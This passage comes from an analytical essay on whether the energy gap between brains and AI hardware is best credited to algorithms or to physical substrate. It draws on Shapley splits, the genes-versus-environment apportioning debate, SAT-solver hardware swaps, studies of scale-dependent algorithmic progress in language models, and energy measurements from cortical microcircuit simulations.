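In a simpler estimate, Ho and colleagues calculate that better algorithms were worth about 22,000 times more computation between 2014 and 2023, while actual computation grew about a million times. Multiplying the two gives total growth of 22 billion times, and computation contributed about 58% of it on a logarithmic scale. This estimate assumes that algorithms and computation contribute separately to progress. Ho and colleagues warn against relying on it because some improvements work only at certain scales, and they never observed a gain as large as 22,000 in their data. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support the warning.

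The Shapley averages in these studies are easier to interpret than one for brains and machines would be. The fitted model can estimate the missing combinations, such as an old algorithm with modern amounts of computation, though the estimates are only as good as the model's fit. More computation also improves the predictions whichever algorithm it is paired with, so the order affects the size of computation's contribution but not its direction, and an average of 20% and 40% is a rough summary of both.

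Averaging +5 and −6 gives a substrate contribution of −0.5, which misleadingly suggests that the material hardly matters and that silicon is about three times as efficient as neurons. In the example, silicon is 100,000 times worse than neurons for the brain's algorithm and a million times better for a transformer, so moving either algorithm would not produce anything like a threefold saving. As percentages, the algorithm would account for 125% of the gap and the substrate for −25%. Audoly and colleagues caution that reading contributions as proportions can mislead when some are negative.

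Very different cases can also have the same Shapley averages. All five cases below have a gap of 100, and the last two columns give these averages in orders of magnitude.

| Brain's algorithm on silicon | Transformer on neurons | Interaction term | Substrate | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>5</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup> | −11 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>5</sup> | −11 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
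| 0.32 | 316 | 0 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

The first and third rows have the same averages, but silicon cuts energy use by a factor of three for both algorithms in the third row and for neither in the first. Swapping the two unknown numbers in the first row gives the second row and reverses the conclusion. Anyone who reports a Shapley split should therefore also report the interaction term, and should not use the average to predict the effect of a new chip or algorithm if the two orders give opposite signs.

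### Genes, environments and the limits of apportioning

Biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about a similar question, whether a trait owes more to genes or to the environment. The dispute grew heated after the psychologist Arthur Jensen published an article on intelligence in 1969. As *Diversity and its causes* recounts, Jensen attributed the difference in average IQ between black and white people to genetic causes. He relied on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences.

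The geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked this reasoning in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006). If two men lay bricks to build a wall, he writes, one can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But that method fails when one man only prepares mortar for his partner to use, and comparing the amounts of mortar and brick would be absurd. He thinks it equally absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

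Scientists had tried to avoid this difficulty by studying variation instead. The analysis of variance, a statistical method, divides an individual's difference from the population average into parts for genes, environment and their interaction, plus a remainder. Lewontin objects that this answers a different question, and that the apparent separation of causes "is a pure illusion". The genetic part is averaged over the environments that happen to be common, and the environmental part over the common genes. If either mixture changes, the shares change too, even though every gene works as it did before.

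Lewontin argues that scientists need the norm of reaction, a table or graph of the trait that each genetic type develops in each environment. In his example, one type does better in the cold and the other in the heat. If the population lives mostly in the cold, an analysis of variance would show a strong effect of genes and almost no interaction between genes and temperature. Over the full range of temperatures, it would show no overall effect of genes and a strong interaction. He also shows that giving everyone the same environment can increase the variation in a population if the types differ more than usual in that environment.

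Crossing lines occur in nature. Lewontin plots the results of experiments by Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky on how well fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. A few types survived poorly at all three, but most survived better at some temperatures than at others, and many of the lines crossed. Nobody can draw such a graph for complex human traits, because researchers can't raise people of the same genetic type in a range of environments.

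The table of E(*a*, *h*) is a norm of reaction with two algorithms in place of genetic types and two substrates in place of environments. There is even less evidence about it than about human traits. People with different genes can share environments, but algorithm and substrate are perfectly correlated across brains and transformers, so an analysis of variance could not separate their effects.

Lewontin allows one exception. If the difference between any two genetic types is the same in every environment, the effects add, and the shares describe how the causes work. For energy measured in logarithms, this is the condition of separability. He distrusts the usual reasons for assuming it. Some scientists assume that effects add because it is the simplest hypothesis, which he calls a prejudice. Others treat it as a first approximation, but such an approximation holds only near the conditions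 where it was measured. Finding a small interaction is also weak evidence that effects add if the study covered a narrow range. Similarly, two GPUs may run most programs with nearly the same relative efficiency, but they are such similar devices that this would be weak evidence about neurons.

In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988, republished online in 2010), the philosopher Elliott Sober starts with a case in which apportioning works. He asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, and says classical physics treats this as a good question. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges. The size of each force does not depend on the other, and the two add up to the total force. Sober contrasts this with nature and nurture, where examining a single organism does not show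 how much of a trait came from its genes.

The particle also shows that two contributions can be separated even when they have opposite signs. If gravity pulls it down with a force of 5 and electricity pushes it up with a force of 8, the net force is 3 upwards. An energy gap could work the same way. Silicon might use five orders of magnitude more energy for every algorithm, and transformers might use three orders of magnitude less on every substrate. The problem in the invented example is that the sign of the substrate's effect depends on the algorithm. There is no counterpart of Coulomb's law for calculating an algorithm's energy use without knowing what it runs on.

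Robert Northcott, another philosopher, agrees with much of Lewontin's criticism but thinks that causes can still have measurable strengths. In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008), he defines a cause's strength as the difference between the effect with the cause and the effect with a stated alternative, with everything else held fixed. The strength therefore depends on the alternative chosen and on the background conditions. In his invented example, a farmer can improve a crop with better fertiliser or better breeds. One fertiliser upgrade adds 7.5 units to the average plant height, while one change of breed adds 2.5. With a different pair of options, the fertiliser adds 3 and the breed adds 5. There is no overall answer to which cause is stronger, so the farmer needs to compare the options actually available.

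Northcott goes further and rejects the common view that responsibility for a single plant's height can't be divided between its genes and its environment. He suggests that this view comes from comparing the plant with one that has no genes or no environment. Without either, there would be no plant, so each cause is credited with the entire height. With a more ordinary comparison, such as another breed or a cheaper fertiliser, the two causes can have different strengths. An energy comparison has the same flaw if it compares the brain with one that has no algorithm or no substrate.

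Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions with more formal tools. *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* finds that heritability does have a causal meaning in the standard model, as the effect that removing genetic differences would have on a population's variation. When genes and environment interact, the usual analysis gets that effect wrong, but a causal model can still give the effect of a particular intervention. *Heritability, causal influence and locality* treats Lewontin's complaint as partly a matter of degree. Some causal relationships hold across more conditions than others, and a local result describes one that does not hold widely.

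These replies seem right, but they don't refute Lewontin's main point. In the invented example, moving the brain's algorithm from neurons to silicon raises the energy by five orders of magnitude, and moving a transformer the same way lowers it by six. Both statements are true and useful to someone planning that change. They conflict only if someone ignores the algorithm and treats each as the effect of silicon in general.

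Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's own examples for blurring the line between the effect of a genetic type and the measurable factors that produce it. Knowing that one variety of a crop grows taller in one location doesn't tell us which genes or soil features are responsible. Similarly, even a complete table of the four energies wouldn't show whether silicon's disadvantage came from its memory, its arithmetic or its wiring, which an engineer would need to know to reduce it.

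Northcott points out that his measure often needs little data, sometimes just two cells of a table. Those two cells have to share a row or a column, so that only one factor differs between them. The two observed pairings share neither, so they give no measure of the strength of the algorithm or the substrate.

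## Cases where algorithm and hardware were swapped

Nobody can yet run a brain's algorithm on a chip, but people can try new software on old computers, and most new computers can run old software. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did both in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, which covers about twenty years of progress on one problem in logic. Their results fill all four cells of the algorithm-by-hardware table, of which only two are filled for brains and transformers.

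### Old and new logic solvers

In propositional satisfiability, or SAT, a solver receives a formula built from true-or-false variables and has to find values that make the formula true, or prove that none exist. In the early 1990s, the leading solvers set one variable at a time and backtracked whenever they reached a contradiction. Later solvers also turn each contradiction into a new constraint, which keeps the search from reaching it again.

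Fichte and colleagues compared three older solvers, Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), with three newer ones, Glucose (2016), CaDiCal (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019). The old machine was a 1999 Pentium III running at 467 megahertz, and the new one had 2019 Intel Xeon processors with a base speed of 2.6 gigahertz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per formula. The benchmark, set-asp-gauss, has 200 formulas from a range of fields, which its makers sampled from earlier competitions to vary the difficulty. An older benchmark was too easy for modern solvers, and many formulas from recent competitions were too large for the old machine.

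With three solvers in each group and 200 formulas, the highest possible score in each cell is 600.

| Formulas solved, out of 600 | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Solvers from 1996–2003** | 158 | 240 |
| **Solvers from 2016–2019** | 281 | 573 |

New solvers on the old machine beat old solvers on the new machine by 281 to 240. The two pairings tied at 124 out of 200 on the number of formulas that at least one solver in the group could solve. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware in this field, with no clear winner.

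The new machine raised the old solvers' score from 158 to 240, a factor of 1.5, and the new solvers' score from 281 to 573, a factor of 2.0, so the scores can't be separated into independent hardware and algorithm factors. On their own, the new machine added 82 solved formulas and the new solvers added 123, but together they added 415, so about half the improvement required both. Each change helped regardless of which came first, so a Shapley average, which averages each change's contribution over both orders, is a fair summary here. On a logarithmic scale, it gives 56% of the improvement to the algorithms and 44% to the hardware.

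However, these scores don't show whether the solvers' running times are separable. If the new machine ran every solver ten times as fast, its 900-second limit would be equivalent to 9,000 seconds on the old machine. Solvers differ in how many more formulas they can finish in the extra time, and that alone could explain why siege went from 37 formulas to 93 while Grasp went only from 73 to 76.

Solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, without hardware tricks, showed similar differences. Fichte and colleagues tested his version of the older backtracking method with and without a preprocessor, a program that simplifies each formula before the search. The preprocessor reduced the number of formulas solved from 6 to 4 on the old machine but raised it from 4 to 45 on the new one, so tests on the old machine alone would have given an engineer no reason to keep it.

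There is also some evidence that particular solvers suit particular machines. MapleSat19, which won a major solver competition in 2019, solved 195 formulas on the new machine, more than any other solver. On the old machine it solved only 77, the fewest of the three newer solvers and fewer than siege solved on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suspect that heavy tuning for modern hardware contributed.

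The experiment could not fully recreate 1999. The old machine ran a 2019 operating system, and the researchers had to edit the code of some old solvers before a modern compiler would accept it. They left out solvers that run many processes in parallel because the old machine could not support them, so the comparison does not measure one of the main strengths of modern chips. They warn that the result may not hold for other formulas or solvers. Both machines used Intel processors, which are far more alike than a processor and a brain.

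Fichte and colleagues decided against inviting others to repeat the contest, because developers might then optimise modern solvers for old hardware and distort the comparison. But it is unclear whether a solver should run unchanged on the other machine or whether an expert should first spend, say, a year adapting it. Adapting the solver would probably improve its score, though it might no longer count as the same algorithm. Anyone who estimates how much energy a brain's algorithm would use on silicon, or the reverse, has to make the same choice.

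### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

Researchers who study language models usually measure an algorithm's compute-equivalent gain and rarely swap hardware. If an old algorithm needs *C* FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain is *f*(*C*). Most estimates have assumed that *f*(*C*) is the same for small and large training runs.

Under that assumption, the measured gains are large. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Ho and colleagues inferred a 22,000-fold gain for language models from published results, rather than testing the improvements directly.

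Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which improvements made up the 22,000. They began with ablations. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced its components with alternatives one at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

Each improvement was small. Moving a rescaling step earlier in each layer saved a factor of 1.87, a better rule for adjusting the weights saved 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order saved 1.44. Together with the move from the LSTM to the transformer, these improvements gave a combined gain of 7.9, well short of the predicted 21.7.

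The gains also failed to multiply when Gundlach and colleagues left the LSTM out. They built a "retro" transformer by reversing four improvements at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was only 1.33. That figure comes from curves fitted to many runs. Comparing individual runs gave 2.7, still below the prediction. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the engine doesn't fit the other parts, so judging engines by this test would exaggerate how much they had improved.

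Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenization raised the total to about 76. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues' proposed explanation is that some gains grow with the size of the training run. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and fitted a curve to each architecture. Loss has a floor, which they put at 1.9, because no model can predict text perfectly. The loss above that floor fell with training compute *C*, in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for transformers and *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for LSTMs.

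Setting the two curves equal shows that an LSTM needs computation proportional to *C*<sup>1.39</sup> to match a transformer trained with computation *C*. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain therefore grows as *C*<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in computation. From 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the budget Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, the gain grows more than 200-fold, although neither algorithm changes.

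A 2022 correction to how developers divide computation between model size and training text produced a second gain that depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets. On a logarithmic scale, this correction and the move to transformers account for 88% of their extrapolated total gain of 3,360-fold. Ho and colleagues' estimate is still 6.5 times larger than that total.

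### Why the rate of progress depends on the reference

If a gain grows with computation, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. Their compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2, a growth rate of 0%. Both rates are correct for the same models, but the first reflects the computation developers save by not using LSTMs, which they abandoned years ago.

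The LessWrong post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage was ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, Ho and colleagues' method would show an extra tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, even though nobody had improved an algorithm. The post concludes that Epoch AI's widely quoted estimate that the required computation halves every eight months is mostly an artefact of this method.

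Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, describes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) how a company could remove the effect of scale from a measured algorithmic gain. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the new model, so the new algorithms appear to be about three times as efficient. The company could instead train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and the 2025 amount of computation, a combination missing from the first comparison. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant scale is only a factor of 2.5.

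### Objections and measurements from 2026

Anson Ho, who led the 22,000-fold study, accepts that scale matters but doubts that it explains everything. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he points out that Gundlach and colleagues tested LSTMs with less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP and extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude. The relationship between scale and gains might change over that range.

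The extrapolated total is fragile. An earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. In their sensitivity test, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moved the total to between 485 and 35,860. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with computation is much more reliable, because they observed it directly within the range they tested.

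Ho acknowledges that his own estimate has problems too. It assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Ho's best guess in early 2026 was that software cuts the training computation needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This guess covers both pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, and later stages of training.

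Ho also objects that Gundlach and colleagues overlook improvements in data. He thinks these may account for most of the gains, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea with another kind of swap. They trained models using different combinations of public recipes for building and training models and public collections of training text, both dating from 2019 to 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes gave 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the combined gain came from data and one third from recipes.

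The effects of recipe and data were much closer to separable in this grid. Adding one number for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variation in the models' test scores. The remaining 12% includes random noise and any interaction. But the models were small, and Patel and Han expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models, which have room for more text of mixed quality. They also think better recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a comparison at a fixed small budget cannot show.

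In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the newest measurements, which give the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a private sample of its own code (Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026)), loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

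This is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but loss falls with more computation, better data or better algorithms, and a graph of loss against time doesn't show which of these lowered it. A LessWrong commenter proposed a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and may then have solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained on larger budgets. If so, part of the acceleration comes from more computing power, and part may come from gains that grow with scale.

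The data have other limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, mainly through later stages of training that the measure leaves out. The test sample was also small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, which may affect comparisons with the oldest models. Anthropic's own curve, published in December, also shows loss falling over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but lists drawbacks to using it as the basis for limits on AI development.

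### More hardware and different hardware

All of these results concern the amount of computation, not the kind of hardware. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments on eight GPUs of a single type. They counted FLOP, and the count for a given training run would be nearly the same on any other chip. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM therefore does not show how either would perform on a different kind of hardware.

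Other improvements depend on the kind of hardware and barely affect the FLOP count. FlashAttention reorganises a transformer's attention step so that the GPU moves less data to and from its main memory. Gundlach and colleagues note that it saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the first version of FlashAttention made some training runs three times as fast. On a chip where moving data took almost no time or energy, FlashAttention would save very little.

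Hardware can also influence which algorithms succeed. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had worked out many of the central ideas by the 1980s, but large networks became practical only when GPUs, originally built for video games, proved well suited to the arithmetic.

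The transformer fits this account because during training it can process all the tokens in a passage at once, which keeps a GPU's many parallel units busy. An LSTM has to process them in order, so much of the chip may sit idle. This idle time adds to the disadvantage of the extra FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues measured. A chip designed for step-by-step processing might remove the idle time, but the LSTM would still need the extra FLOP.

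The amount of hardware also affects which algorithms survive. Gundlach and colleagues point out that improvements whose benefits grow with scale may look modest in small tests, and some might even make small models worse. Researchers can recognise such improvements only if they can afford large experiments. GPUs therefore probably helped the transformer both by suiting its arithmetic and by making computation cheap enough for its advantage to show.

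Developers choose and refine algorithms for the hardware they have, which makes it harder to judge an algorithm apart from its hardware. Today's transformers have had years of tuning on GPUs, while algorithms suited to other devices have had little. Running a transformer on an unfamiliar substrate could therefore make the substrate look worse than it would with an algorithm tuned for it.

When a chip and an algorithm are adapted to each other, it is also easy to count the same gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company that buys chips that calculate with less precise numbers. Its engineers adapt their training method so that the lower precision does little harm, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. The engineers could call this algorithmic progress, while an outsider would see only that the new chips do more operations per dollar. Multiplying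 the two gives 1.3 × 1.3, or 1.69, when the real saving was 1.3. The post's author suspects that such double counting inflated a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic progress was worth about a factor of 4 a year. However, the author reports having no experience of training language models, and Amodei may also have been including better data.

The same post tries to break down a real saving in training costs. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. By early 2026, a small open project called nanochat could match GPT-2's performance in three hours on eight H100 GPUs, for $73. The post divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for tuning to the hardware and 8 for better data. Many other sets of factors would also multiply to 600, and the post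 offers this one only as a plausible example. It adds that GPUs have become better suited to transformers since 2019 in ways that their price per operation may not capture. The split could be tested by training both models on both sets of chips, a test that isn't available for a brain and a data centre.

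## Running the brain's algorithm on silicon

Neuroscientists run models of brain tissue on ordinary computers and measure the energy this takes. These simulations are the closest thing to the first crossed pairing, the brain's algorithm on silicon. What we can conclude from them about the efficiency gap depends on how much of the brain a program must copy to count as running the brain's algorithm.

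### Three levels of detail

At the most detailed level in common use, the brain's algorithm includes the ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane. The program calculates the current through each type of channel along each branch of each neuron. A far simpler program treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and spikes when the total crosses a threshold. Under the loosest definition, any program that does what the brain does would qualify.

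That last reading is too loose, because an algorithm is a procedure, and a program that shares none of the brain's steps is a different algorithm. Under that reading, a transformer that writes as well as a person would count as the brain's algorithm, and the whole energy gap would be due to hardware by definition. Qwen 3 32B used about a twentieth of the brain's energy per word on its GPU, so silicon would be rated 20 times more energy-efficient than neurons.

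The choice between the other two levels greatly affects how much computation is needed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, which estimates that running a human brain takes from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs.

Carlsmith asks how much computation would be enough to match the brain's performance, and uses four methods:

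- The mechanistic method estimates the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Carlsmith finds estimates of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s plausible.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate and scales up to the whole. Carlsmith gives it less weight. He treats estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low, while some neural network models of the retina point to higher numbers.
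- The limit method combines the brain's energy budget with the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit. It gives an upper bound, and Carlsmith puts the chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s below 10%.
- The communication method uses the rate at which information moves around the brain. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and has not vetted its estimates.

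*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives the Landauer limit as 3.48 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures per joule at 27°C, so by the limit method, 20 watts allows at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gets 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, but only because it uses an energy per erasure less than half the standard value.

A Rubin GPU reaches about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J at its peak with 16-bit numbers. At that efficiency, the estimates imply very different amounts of power.

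| Computation | Where the figure comes from | Power at Rubin's peak efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | Low end of the mechanistic range | 5 watts |
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | More likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith | 500 watts |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | High end of the mechanistic range | 50 kilowatts |
| 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s | Unlikely to be too little, according to Carlsmith | 500 megawatts |
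| 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s | Top of the range cited from the 2008 roadmap | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts |

In the first row, silicon would be four times as efficient as the brain, while in the last it would need about three times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* does a similar conversion in reverse. It puts the brain at 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/J, or 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s on 20 watts, and concludes that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than digital chips in sustained use.

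All these conversions assume that a chip uses its energy for arithmetic. Carlsmith's estimates assume a computer with enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, but he warns that memory and bandwidth are often the bottleneck in brain modelling. Measurements of simulations show how much energy a FLOP count can leave out.

### A square millimetre of cortex

The best measurements come from a model of the cortical microcircuit, the network of neurons under about one square millimetre of the brain's surface. Potjans and Diesmann built it from experimental data, including the wiring of rat and cat cortex. It has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Each neuron is a single point with a voltage. Incoming spikes raise or lower the voltage, which otherwise leaks back to its resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes, resets and does not respond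 to input for two milliseconds. The simulation usually advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond.

*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth et al., 2025) reviews how the model became a standard benchmark for brain simulators. Ten seconds of simulated activity contain about 2.5 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events. Researchers divide the energy of the run by the number of synaptic events, and they accept a result only if the neurons fire with the right rates, irregularity and correlations. The benchmarked simulators therefore all run almost the same algorithm to about the same accuracy.

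*Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* reported the first measurements in 2018, comparing the model on a cluster of Intel processors and on SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic computer that links thousands of small processors through a network designed for spikes. Both used nearly 6 microjoules per event. Graphics chips soon used less. In *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions in Terms of Speed*, a small GPU module called the Jetson TX2 used 0.30 microjoules per event, though it took about 25 seconds to simulate one second of activity. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) measured 0.33 microjoules on one server with newer AMD processors, which ran the model faster than real time.

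Keeping memory close to the arithmetic brought further gains. Several of these systems use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. One called neuroAIx reached 48 nanojoules in 2023. Lindqvist and Podobas (2024), in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, fitted the whole simulation onto a single FPGA and reported 21 nanojoules for the board, or 9 for the chip alone. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, reported 13.16 nanojoules on four IPUs, Graphcore's machine-learning accelerators.

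| Year | Hardware | Nanojoules per event | What the power figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Intel cluster | 5,800 | Servers and the network switch between them |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 5,900 | Boards, measured at the mains, minus the idle power of the rack |
| 2018 | Jetson TX2 | 300 | The whole development kit, at the mains |
| 2021 | AMD server | 330 | The whole server, at the rack's power supply |
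| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 48 | Boards, with external memory and peripherals |
| 2024 | One FPGA | 21 | The whole board, including unused peripherals |
| 2024 | One FPGA | 9 | The chip alone |
| 2026 | Four IPUs | 13.16 | The four devices, without the host computer |

The IPU figure is easy to reproduce. Simulating 15 minutes of activity took 11,362 joules and produced 222.6 million spikes, each of which reached 3,880 neurons on average, which gives about 13 nanojoules per event. The FPGA figure is harder to confirm. Lindqvist and Podobas give the chip's power as 16.3 watts and the run time as 8.13 seconds. Multiplying these and dividing by the 9.6 billion events that Senk and colleagues count in a ten-second run gives about 14 nanojoules per event, and the same calculation for the whole board gives 38. Lindqvist and Podobas may have counted events differently. If events were counted the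 same way, the FPGA and the IPUs would use about the same energy per event.

The energy per event fell about 440-fold in eight years from the Intel cluster to the IPUs. Part of this fall comes from measuring different equipment, since the cluster's figure covers whole servers and the IPUs' figure leaves out the computer that controls them. None of the figures includes the energy used to build the network before the simulation starts. Building it took about ten hours on SpiNNaker in 2018 and a little over two minutes on the IPUs.

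The rest of the fall came from both better chips and better programs. In most cases, Senk and colleagues can't say how much each contributed, because researchers usually replaced both at once and old versions of the software are hard to run on new machines. SpiNNaker is an exception. In *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) kept the same chips but gave different jobs to different groups of processors, which cut the energy from 5.9 microjoules to 0.60. This tenfold saving came from software alone, so the first figure depended as much on the programmers' experience with the machine as on its silicon.

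The energy SpiNNaker uses per event also depends on which spiking network it simulates. Earlier tests had measured 20 nanojoules per event, almost 300 times less than the microcircuit's first result. Those networks used time steps ten times as long as the microcircuit's, and networks in neuromorphic tests of that kind typically have about a tenth as many synapses per neuron as real cortex.

### Matching a synaptic event

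The substrate factor is the energy an algorithm uses on silicon divided by the energy it uses on neurons. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain uses roughly 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules per event. The IPUs simulating the microcircuit use 13,160 picojoules per event, about 45,000 to 450,000 times as much. Simulating the whole human brain at the IPUs' energy per event would draw 0.9 to 9 megawatts.

*Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* gives a separate estimate of 0.019 to 0.76 picojoules per event for mammalian cortex. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how often neurons fire, because the same total energy means more energy per event if neurons fire less often. With these figures, the factor is between about 17,000 and 690,000, so the two estimates largely agree.

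If one multiplication and one addition on an AI chip could stand in for a synaptic event, the pair would use about 0.2 picojoules on Rubin, whose peak at 1,800 watts works out at about 0.1 picojoules per 8-bit operation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* lists about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> 8-bit operations per joule for the older B200, but that figure is for sparse operation, which counts operations the chip skips because the weights are zero. Halving it gives 0.1 picojoules per operation again. Both numbers assume peak performance, and Rubin's energy per operation would be about a quarter higher at the 2,300-watt rating, but they are good enough to show that silicon and neurons use roughly the same energy per synaptic event.

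Specialised chips fall between these cases. According to *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions in Terms of Speed*, digital chips with dedicated spiking circuits, such as Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth, need about 20 picojoules per event. Some analogue chips, which use a physical voltage to represent a neuron's voltage, need about 0.1 picojoules.

| What stands for one synaptic event on silicon | Picojoules | Substrate factor |
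|---|---|---|
| Event on an efficient analogue chip | 0.1 | 0.4–4 |
| 8-bit multiplication and addition, Rubin at peak | 0.2 | 0.7–7 |
| 16-bit multiplication and addition, Rubin at peak | 0.9 | 3–30 |
| Event on Loihi or TrueNorth | 20 | 70–700 |
| Event in the microcircuit model, four IPUs | 13,160 | 45,000–450,000 |
| Event in the microcircuit model, 2018 cluster | 5,800,000 | 20 million–200 million |

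Leaving aside the outdated cluster, the substrate factor runs from about 1 to above 10<sup>5</sup>, so the split depends heavily on which value is used. Suppose a data centre uses 100 times the brain's energy on a task, and the split changes the substrate before the algorithm. If the factor is 1, the algorithm accounts for the whole gap. If it is 10<sup>5</sup>, moving to silicon raises energy use by five orders of magnitude, and switching to the transformer's algorithm then lowers it by three. Measurements of real chips could be used to defend either result.

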